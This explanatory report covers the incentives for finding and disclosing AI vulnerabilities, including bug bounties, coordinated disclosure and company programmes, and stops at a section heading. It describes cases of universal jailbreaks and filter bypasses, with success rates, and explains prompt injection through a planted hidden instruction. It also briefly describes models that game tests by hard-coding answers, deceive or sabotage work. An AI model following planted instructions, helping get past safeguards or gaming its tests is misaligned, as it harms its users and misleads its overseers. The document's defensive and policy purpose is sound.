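# Incentives in finding and disclosing AI vulnerabilities

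## What is an AI vulnerability, and who looks for one?

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that someone could exploit, or that could lead to harm without anyone exploiting it. These weaknesses occur in language models (the systems behind chatbots), in the ordinary software around them, and in AI agents, which act for a user by browsing the web, sending email or running code. Companies that develop AI, freelancers, security firms, university researchers, non-profits and government institutes all look for them. Pay, legal protection and credit differ greatly between these groups and influence which weaknesses people look for and whom they tell.

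Rich Barton-Cooper found a vulnerability while working on something else. In August 2025 he was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building a tool that wrote fake records of AI agents misbehaving, as practice material for software that monitors for real misbehaviour. One afternoon that September, he wondered whether someone with bad intentions could reuse the tool's instructions, which he had planned to release (Barton-Cooper, 2026, *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*). Two or three hours later he had a text that got a detailed answer from a leading model when he inserted a forbidden question. After about three days he had confirmed that it worked, without tailoring, on three of the four leading models of the time.

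A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer has trained or filtered it to refuse. His was a universal jailbreak, meaning that it worked across a whole set of forbidden questions. He later ran it with 179 questions about weapons and cyberattacks on 23 models from seven developers. The nine most susceptible models fully answered between 84 and 100 percent of the questions, while Anthropic's recent models fully answered none.

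Someone holding such a thing can report it, publish it, sell it, exploit it or say nothing.

Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak the same month. The established practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes only after the developer has had time to respond. Some companies add a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Reporting the jailbreak was harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, recount that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI, enclosing screenshots of its model's answers,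 and received only an automated reply. Some developers have since fixed the problem, while others have kept releasing new models without addressing it.

Publishing brings credit and puts pressure on a slow developer, but it may also make the method available to anyone who wants it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers still post their finds on X. Finders can also combine options, as Barton-Cooper did when he eventually published how often his text worked on each model but withheld the text itself.

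There is less evidence about sales. Anthropic has warned that a finder with no legitimate, well-paid outlet might turn to a black market, but this is a guess about motives, not a report of an actual sale. Exploitation is better documented. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

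When a researcher finds a flaw and doesn't report it, there is no record to count. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, believe that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when other developers' systems share the problem. Some lack legal protection, and some cannot work out what to report or to whom.

### Flaws, hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities

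*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a shared form for reporting AI failures, defines four overlapping terms used in the field. A flaw, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A vulnerability has the same definition as a hazard, but safety engineers say "hazard", while security professionals, with software threats in mind, say "vulnerability".

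The form sorts reports with a few yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Barton-Cooper's text was a vulnerability as soon as he wrote it, and it would have become part of an incident if someone had used it to hurt people. A chatbot that occasionally gives the wrong dose of a medicine is a hazard that involves no attacker.

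The first definition depends on the word "policy", and people can disagree about whether a given behaviour breaks one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong filters against use in cyberattacks, and researchers at Amazon found a way past them. What they found is in dispute. On his weblog, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House's report on the matter. By her account, the model refused to review some code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code, and they then used a multistep manual process to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended".

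The US government disagreed, and acted on the finding before anyone had settled whether it was a flaw at all. Calls to Washington about Amazon's finding directly preceded the order to suspend the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The order, an export control dated 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as a minor jailbreak that reaches only requests the filters block as a precaution. The company reserves "narrow harmful" for a jailbreak that unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour and "universal" for one that unlocks a whole class. Anthropic has an obvious interest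 in the mildest label, but it also reported that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses in the code, and Moussouris said that the company was not paying her.

### Five classes of failure

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) divides the vulnerabilities of AI products into conventional ones, which are in the hardware and software needed to build and run the AI, and AI-based ones, in which an adversary manipulates the AI itself. In October 2026, a team at the company Parameter found a conventional vulnerability in the web page around ChatGPT's model. Just by opening a shared conversation, a user could give its sender control of their account, including their private chats. A security tester from 2015 would have recognised the fault. OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, according to *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026).

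Prompt injection is newer. Someone plants text in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows that text instead of its user. For example, a recipe page might contain a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of saucepan, and an assistant asked only for the recipe might then recommend that brand. This example is harmless, but the same trick can do harm when the agent has access to someone's email. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 withstood 71 percent of such attacks without extra safeguards and 89 percent with them, figures that Willison called "still really bad".

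In a mild case of a jailbreak for dangerous knowledge, a model declines to explain how to pick a lock, then explains it once the user rewords the request. Governments worry about jailbreaks that concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, stresses the difference between a universal jailbreak and a single bad reply. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he describes a universal jailbreak as a method for consistently getting accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a real project would need.

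A single bad reply, such as a chatbot inventing a museum's opening hours, belongs with harmful or false content. In a more serious case, the British firm Mindgard found in 2026 that small changes to a widely known prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images without being directly asked. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a BBC story, adds that OpenAI introduced further safeguards and that the researchers say they then found ways around them. Mindgard's prompt was also a jailbreak, so the classes partly overlap.

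Misaligned behaviour occurs when a model pursues something its developer or user did not intend, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging work or gaming its grading. In a harmless example, a coding model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it writes the expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. Anthropic measured this behaviour in 2025 and found it 67 percent less often, on average, in Claude Opus 4 than in the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Such cases involve no attack, so there is no break-in to demonstrate, and someone has to notice the behaviour by reading what the model did.

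### Why these flaws are unlike software bugs

A conventional bug usually recurs when someone repeats the steps, but a language model's output is partly random, and small changes in settings shift the odds. Barton-Cooper's text got full answers from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, 99 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 24 percent of the time with it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning raised the rate from 92 to 99 percent. A developer therefore learns little from a screenshot of one bad answer, and Longpre and Appel want reports to state how often the bad output appears.

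Low rates also understate the risk, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 11 percent rate at which attempts got past Claude Opus 4's safeguards, twenty attempts would give about a 90 percent chance. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, and a developer may notice them.

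AI vulnerabilities can also be harder to fix than conventional ones. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that small code changes often fix conventional vulnerabilities, but many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. The paper also acknowledges that ordinary software has some long-lived vulnerabilities that can't be patched.

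Prompt injection shows where the difference comes from. It resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection by sending the user's text through a channel that the database never treats as commands. A language model has no such channel, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. For that reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

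Developers can still do something, but how much is disputed. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples. The repair of Fable 5 partly supports both positions. Anthropic trained a new filter within about two weeks, and it stops the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. Fixing a flaw this way annoys customers, which patching a login page rarely does. The difficulty of fixing AI flaws also affects the people who find them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) records that some firms exclude AI flaws from their bounties on the grounds that the flaws can't be reproduced or have no direct fix.

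Finally, a flaw may be transferable, meaning that it affects models from several developers. A single text by Barton-Cooper jailbroke models from several companies. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, jailbreaks that researchers found on small, freely downloadable models have transferred directly to the leading commercial ones, so an attacker can practise in private. A bounty hunter deals with one company at a time, but *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats shared reporting as urgent, partly because transferable flaws are common.

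### The finders

Longpre and Appel group testers by their distance from the developer. First-party testers work inside the company, second-party testers work under contract to it, and third-party testers have no contract with it. Much of this work is called red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The table shows each group's typical arrangement, but individual contracts vary.

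| Finder | Who pays | Access | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters | The developer, per accepted report | The public product; some programmes admit only approved applicants | Often only what the developer agrees to |
| Commercial firms | Clients, including developers | Public products, or more under contract | What the contract allows, plus finds from their own unpaid research |
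| Academics | Universities and grant-givers | Public products and downloadable models | Their results, at some legal risk |
| Independent testers | Often nobody | Public products and downloadable models | Their results, at some legal risk |
| Non-profit evaluators | Donors, and in some cases developers | Public products; unreleased models by agreement | Their own tests of public products; other work as agreed |
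| Government evaluators | Taxpayers | Unreleased models and safeguards, by agreement | What secrecy rules and agreements permit |
| The developer's staff | The developer | The fullest, including the model's internals | What the employer approves |

The same person can belong to more than one of these categories. Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak as a researcher at MATS and wrote about it in a personal capacity. He also argued for reform alongside Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several developers.

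Programmes that pay people to find AI vulnerabilities tend to restrict what they can publish. Anthropic's paid programme for CBRN jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing flaws, even resolved ones, without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic opened a separate, unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks, where anyone may submit without a confidentiality agreement and publish after coordinating the timing.

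Commercial firms can make money from attention as well as fees. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched a public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Hacktron, a small Indian firm, got national television coverage in the United States, including CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, after breaking into OpenAI with the help of a model from its rival Anthropic.

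A non-profit can publicly name vulnerable models, as FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It ranked four models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on their budget, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing days later, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

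Government evaluators often see more than other testers but disclose less publicly. Davies's team has worked with most of the leading developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic reported that the center found them extraordinarily strong. Since 2024, Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, to assess nuclear and radiological risks. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

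## What does the software industry's experience with bug bounties predict?

Bounties for AI flaws are a few years old, so most of the evidence on how finders respond to bounties comes from ordinary software. Software companies were slow to start paying. Donald Knuth was sending cheques to people who found errors in TeX, his typesetting program, in 1985, and the browser company Netscape offered rewards from 1995. Many other companies treated outsiders who reported bugs as intruders. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes well-publicised cases in which companies sued finders or stopped them from speaking at conferences. Some finders published everything they knew to force a repair, and coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise.

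Google opened its bug bounty programme in 2010 and paid out more than $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The Pentagon invited hackers to attack its systems in 2016. By then, companies such as HackerOne were running bounties on behalf of others. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that HackerOne's total payouts reached $100 million in May 2020, half of it from the previous year. *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* describes bug bounties as an alternative regime that industry built from standard contracts while lawmakers and courts struggled with overbroad anti-hacking laws.

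Some researchers still feared lawsuits. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, nearly a quarter of whom had held back a vulnerability because they feared liability and the company had no policy on how to report one.

### Where finders spend their time

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, collected data on the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. After that the rate fell roughly as *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so a programme received bugs at about 40 percent of its earlier rate once it was ten times as old.

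The same data show why an individual finder would leave a programme. Within one programme, the chance of a finder reaching a *k*th bug fell as *k*^−1.85, while the total reward collected by that point rose only as *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as *k*^−0.45, so the payoff for the tenth bug is about a third of that for the first. Across all programmes, the payoff rose slightly, as *k*^0.19. A finder therefore did better by switching programmes than by continuing to search the same one. Finders apparently did switch. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing one.

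Sridhar and Ng dispute this last result. They point out that companies may open programmes because they see existing ones receiving many reports, which would confuse cause and effect. However, that would make new programmes look better for existing ones than they are, so it doesn't explain the drop. Their own study used HackerOne's internal records from 2014 to 2020, with over 50,000 valid reports. To isolate the effect of new programmes, they used the number of data breaches in the news, which might prompt a company to start a programme regardless of how other programmes were doing. They found no statistically significant effect on existing programmes, and suggest that HackerOne had recruited enough new hackers to keep up with the new programmes. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in this finding, but the data are much better than what Maillart and colleagues had.

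Both studies found that older programmes receive fewer reports. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. The median programme received four a month.

### What more money buys

Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in output for each one percent change in pay. Sridhar and Ng put it between 0.1 and 0.2 for valid bug reports, so doubling the rewards would bring perhaps 10 to 20 percent more of them. They conclude that many hackers work mainly for experience, reputation or the good of others. But they had no measure of severity, so they counted trivial and disastrous bugs equally.

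Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) could separate the two in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, but did not change the rewards for the lowest tier. The researchers, who work at Google, compared the bugs that outsiders reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months after it. The data covered 957 bugs from 487 people.

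Overall, the average payment per bug rose by 177 percent and the number of bugs by 37 percent, an elasticity of about 0.2, at the top of Sridhar and Ng's range. For Tier 0 bugs, the estimated elasticity was 7.2, and their share of all bugs rose from under 1 percent to nearly 7 percent. The plausible range for that elasticity is wide, from 2.2 to 32, because Tier 0 bugs had been so rare that a few more made a large percentage difference. Still, Google received about three more of them every month, and there was no comparable rise in two Google programmes that had not changed their posted rewards.

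The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but people who already knew Google's products turned to harder targets, and a small group of very productive newcomers arrived. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of finder. Incidental finders report bugs they happen to come across and barely consider the reward, while professionals look for the bugs that pay best. The study can't rule out other causes, such as changes in what black-market buyers were offering, but it is the best evidence that a bounty can get skilled people to look for a particular kind of bug.

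In January 2016, Laszka and colleagues read the rules of 111 HackerOne programmes and compared them with the number of bugs each programme had resolved. After allowing for the average bounty, the programme's age and the popularity of the company's website, they found that programmes that stated how they would treat duplicates (reports of a bug someone else had already sent in) had resolved about 47 more bugs, and programmes with a clause on public disclosure about 60 more. A clause on legal action made no clear difference. Only 54 programmes had enough data for this comparison, and a company that writes careful rules probably runs a careful programme in other ways too.

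According to CEPR, an economics research network, more than 90 percent of new bug bounty programmes in recent years were private, open only to finders the company invited.

### A finder's expected return

These findings fit a simple model of how a finder might choose what to work on:

**return per hour = (chance of finding × chance of acceptance × reward + reputation − legal and account risk) ÷ hours**

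The chance of acceptance depends on whether the company agrees that the flaw is real, that it falls within the programme's scope and that nobody reported it earlier. Laszka and colleagues cite figures showing that 35 to 55 percent of reports were invalid, depending on the platform, and note that duplicates outnumbered valid reports in Google's programme and on the platform Bugcrowd. Reputation can matter more than cash to a student looking for a job. Account risk is the chance that the company suspends the finder's account for testing its product.

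The figures in this table are invented, and leave reputation and risk at zero.

| Target | Chance of finding | Chance of acceptance | Reward | Hours | Return per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.2 | 0.8 | $5,000 | 40 | $20 |
| Rare misaligned behaviour | 0.05 | 0.1 | $7,500 | 200 | $0.19 |
| The same behaviour, ten times the reward | 0.05 | 0.1 | $75,000 | 200 | $1.88 |
| The same behaviour, ten times the reward, better acceptance | 0.05 | 0.8 | $75,000 | 200 | $15 |

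The data leak returns 0.2 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $800 for 40 hours of work, or $20 an hour. The misaligned behaviour carries a 50% larger reward but returns about a hundredth as much per hour. With ten times the reward, it would still return only about a tenth as much as the data leak. To match the data leak by raising the reward alone, the company would have to offer $800,000. If it also accepted reports of misaligned behaviour as readily as it accepts data leaks, $100,000 would be enough.

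Different invented numbers would change the gap, and a finder who was already studying deception would count far fewer hours. But because the reward is multiplied by the chance of acceptance, a chance near zero makes the expected payment tiny for almost any reward. For example, SecurityWeek reports that Google's bounty for AI products excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still encourages people to report them.

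### Paying for what is easy to measure

A company that pays well for reports of data leaks and nothing for reports of misaligned behaviour may draw people away from looking for misaligned behaviour. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the general problem in 1991. They considered a worker who divides limited effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A school, for example, can measure test scores much more easily than curiosity. If it pays teachers a large bonus for scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on everything else.

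The simplest version of their model has one task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The best bonus for the measured task is proportional to *B*₁ − *kB*₂, where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The factor *k* reflects how strongly the tasks compete for the worker's effort. It is zero if they don't compete, and the employer can then ignore the unmeasured task when setting the bonus. When the tasks do compete, the best bonus shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more important, and can fall to zero. A plain salary may then work better, if the worker cares enough to do some of both tasks.

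The Google data offer partial support. As Tier 0 bugs became more common, the share of bugs in Tier 2, a middling category, fell from about 29 to 14 percent, which suggests that different kinds of bugs compete for the same people's time. However, Google can measure Tier 2 bugs, so this was a shift between two paid tasks. The share of Tier 3 bugs, for which the reward hadn't changed, did not fall.

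Bounty hunters also differ from teachers in that they aren't employees, so a company can't move them onto a salary, but it can give the unmeasured work to someone else. Holmström and Milgrom recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A company would follow their advice if it offered a bounty for data leaks and had salaried staff look for deception. The multitask problem is then mostly harmless, unless the company treats the bounty as a substitute for the staff, or the bounty pays so well that the staff leave to hunt data leaks.

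### What carries over to AI

The finding that skilled people respond to relative pay should apply to AI too, since many of them can choose between an AI company's bounty and a conventional one. The warning about liability should also apply. If a company is vague about what it permits, some people who have already found vulnerabilities won't report them for fear of legal action.

The pattern of falling returns may apply less well to AI. In ordinary software, finders run out of easy bugs because the company fixes them. AI developers replace their models often, and each new model may bring new flaws, so a release could have the same effect as launching a new bounty programme. Maillart and colleagues expected something similar for major software updates, and advised companies to advertise them to finders. But if the developer can't fix an easy flaw, finders will keep reporting it, and only the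 first will be paid.

The benefit of a large crowd may also shrink. Maillart and colleagues found that doubling the number of researchers slightly more than doubled the number of bugs found. They attribute this to differences in people's skills and habits, which lead them to test software in different ways. If most finders now rely on the same few AI models to search, their tests may be more alike, and a larger crowd would produce more duplicate reports.

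The biggest difference is that a company and a finder may disagree about whether an AI model's behaviour is a flaw at all, as happened with Fable 5. The studies of software bounties count reports that the company has judged valid. They can show what happens when a company changes the reward for something it already accepts, as Google did in 2024, but they provide very little evidence about a category that companies hardly ever accept. A large elasticity for Tier 0 bugs is therefore no reason to expect the same for misaligned behaviour.

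All of these studies also describe human effort. Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools for finding and reporting bugs became popular.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Those tools changed the result of the formula by reducing the time it takes to produce a report. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone uses an AI model to write a bug report in five minutes, and that the report has a 1 percent chance of earning $1,000. The expected return is $120 an hour, six times that of the person looking for a data leak. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check each report, the company spends an average of 50 hours of staff time for every valid bug, and the sender pays for none of it.

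Triage, the sorting of reports by validity and seriousness, already took a lot of work. Sridhar and Ng found that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 AI-written "slop" sometimes increased reviewers' workload to a critical level. In March 2026 Google began to demand stronger proof from people reporting bugs in its open-source software. Google said many AI-generated reports described impossible ways to trigger a bug or concerned bugs with little effect on security (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)).

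GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, cut its public bug bounties in July. GitHub (2026) said its queue was growing and it wanted fewer "low-effort and AI-generated reports". From 27 July, its public programme pays $250 for a low-severity bug and $10,000 for a critical one, down from $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical bug (The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026)). A permanent invitation-only programme pays $1,000 for a low-severity bug and at least $30,000 for a critical one. To qualify, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Researchers without a track record can submit up to four reports at first.

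This design fits the earlier studies. If casual finders barely respond to the price, paying them less loses few good reports, while the private tier keeps the professionals, who do respond to it. The drawback is that it favours keeping proven finders over recruiting new ones. Maillart and colleagues advised companies to do the opposite, because they found that each person discovers only a limited number of bugs in any one programme.

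On 1 October 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme still accepts reports about supply-chain security, and Google expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it is directing finders to its other bounties, including the one for AI products. The paused programme had never been a large source of bugs. Wang and colleagues counted around 15 confirmed vulnerabilities a month from it and one other Google programme combined in 2023 and 2024. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for making bug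 hunting faster and more productive.

Google's praise and its complaint can both be right, because AI tools also find many real bugs. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for bugs found in open-source software, paused its payouts in the spring. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between finding bugs and being able to fix them (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Better filters against false reports would not solve that problem, because someone still has to fix the real bugs.

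*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that unproven reports will lose value, while well-documented ones that save the company work will earn a premium. Google has already moved that way. It cut some rewards for Chrome and raised some for Android, and now prefers short reports containing little more than a way to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A finder can meet that standard for a data leak with a few lines of code. For a model that sabotages one task in a hundred, the evidence might be several hundred transcripts and an argument about what the developer intended, and a reviewer with a queue of automated reports is unlikely to read it all.

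## Which AI flaws do company bounties pay for?

Company bounties pay mostly for AI flaws that resemble conventional vulnerabilities, such as an assistant revealing one customer's data to another. Almost none pay for false statements, and few pay for jailbreaks. The main exceptions are small programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer approved testers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on questions about biological risks.

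The broadest survey of these rules is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They used lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, to select 264 companies that build AI products, then searched for each company's vulnerability reporting policy. Where a policy mentioned AI, they recorded which kinds of flaw the company accepted. Their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened several of their current programmes.

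### What companies accept

Ninety-six of the 264 companies (36 percent) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. About 40 percent ran a bounty, 16 percent accepted reports without paying for them, and the other 8 percent gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build their own models, almost half mentioned AI flaws, and 8 percent had no reporting channel.

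A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had a policy that didn't mention AI, but it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through the assistant. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their report forms, so finders can send AI flaws to companies that have never said whether they want them. Piao and colleagues counted 115 such companies. Finders have to guess how likely these companies are to accept a report, so they are less likely to waste their time if they choose a company with clear rules.

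The 48 companies that mentioned AI named particular kinds of flaw as in or out of scope 140 times. This table shows eight of those kinds.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
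| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are small, so a few new policies could change the percentages a lot, but the pattern is clear. Companies nearly always accept a flaw when they can describe it as a breach of an ordinary security goal. An attacker who reads another customer's records causes the same problem whether they used a database command or a chatbot prompt. Companies also often accept model extraction, probably because the model is their own valuable property. They usually exclude jailbreaks and false statements, which mostly don't threaten their systems or other customers' accounts. None of the study's named categories covers a model that deceives its user or sabotages its work.

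Reward amounts are less of an obstacle than limits on which flaws qualify. Of the 33 bounties the researchers found with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list for AI and conventional flaws. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw was higher than its top reward for a conventional one.

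### What the largest developers offer

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000. Finders reported 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). The company paid no reward for reports of problems with the model's behaviour, which it asked people to send through a separate form. It said such problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

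Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic described its own position somewhat differently in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, saying it had already been rewarding invited researchers for such flaws. But people who weren't invited had nowhere to get paid for finding them.

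There are now more programmes, and their terms differ widely. In the table below, Google's figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Meta's scope comes from *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison of companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and may have changed since. A dash means unknown, not absent.

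| Programme | Pays for | Top reward | Who may enter | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public | — |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public | — |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Confidentiality agreement |
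| Anthropic, security | Conventional vulnerabilities | — | Public | — |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Approved applicants | Company must consent to disclosure |
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Nothing | Public | No agreement, but coordinated timing |
| Google, AI products | Assistants that take harmful actions or leak data, theft of models | $20,000 | Public | — |
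| Microsoft, AI products | Model extraction, manipulated inputs and other attacks on AI | — | — | — |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | — | — | — |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | — | — | — | — |

Anthropic's security bounty was invitation-only until 7 May 2026 (Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026)). SpaceXAI has an address for safety reports, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from it.

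Whether Google pays for an AI flaw depends on the harm it causes. Its AI bounty excludes prompt injections by themselves, but it pays when someone uses one to make another person's assistant take a harmful action or leak private email. Rewards are higher for more important products, so the same flaw earns more in Google Search than in NotebookLM, a research assistant.

OpenAI offers much more for security reports than for safety reports. OpenAI (2026) says its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, covers problems that pose real risks but don't count as security vulnerabilities. The top reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with suggested fixes, and SecurityWeek adds that OpenAI keeps full discretion over the amount. The top security reward was already $100,000 at the time. Pogorelec reports that in November 2026, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its security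 reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. It also added bonuses for well-documented reports, for loyal finders and for testing new features. The best possible security report now earns about 23 times as much as the best possible safety report.

Typical payments differed much less than the maximum rewards. A few days after the safety bounty opened, it had made two awards averaging $500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The security bounty had made 417 awards since 2023, with an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. A finder choosing between the two in spring 2026 would have been wrong to go by the maximum rewards. However, the November increase has probably widened the gap in typical payments, since it also raised payments for medium findings.

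The safety bounty has also made few awards. It had made six by the time of the Effective Altruism Forum post, some months after the launch, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust. Other possibilities are that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI reads its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

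Skilled finders may be busy with conventional bugs. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers across all its products, or about $35,600 each. That average is per person, not per report, and individual earnings vary widely. But someone who can earn that much from conventional bugs has little financial reason to learn a new field in which the last few awards averaged $250.

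### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

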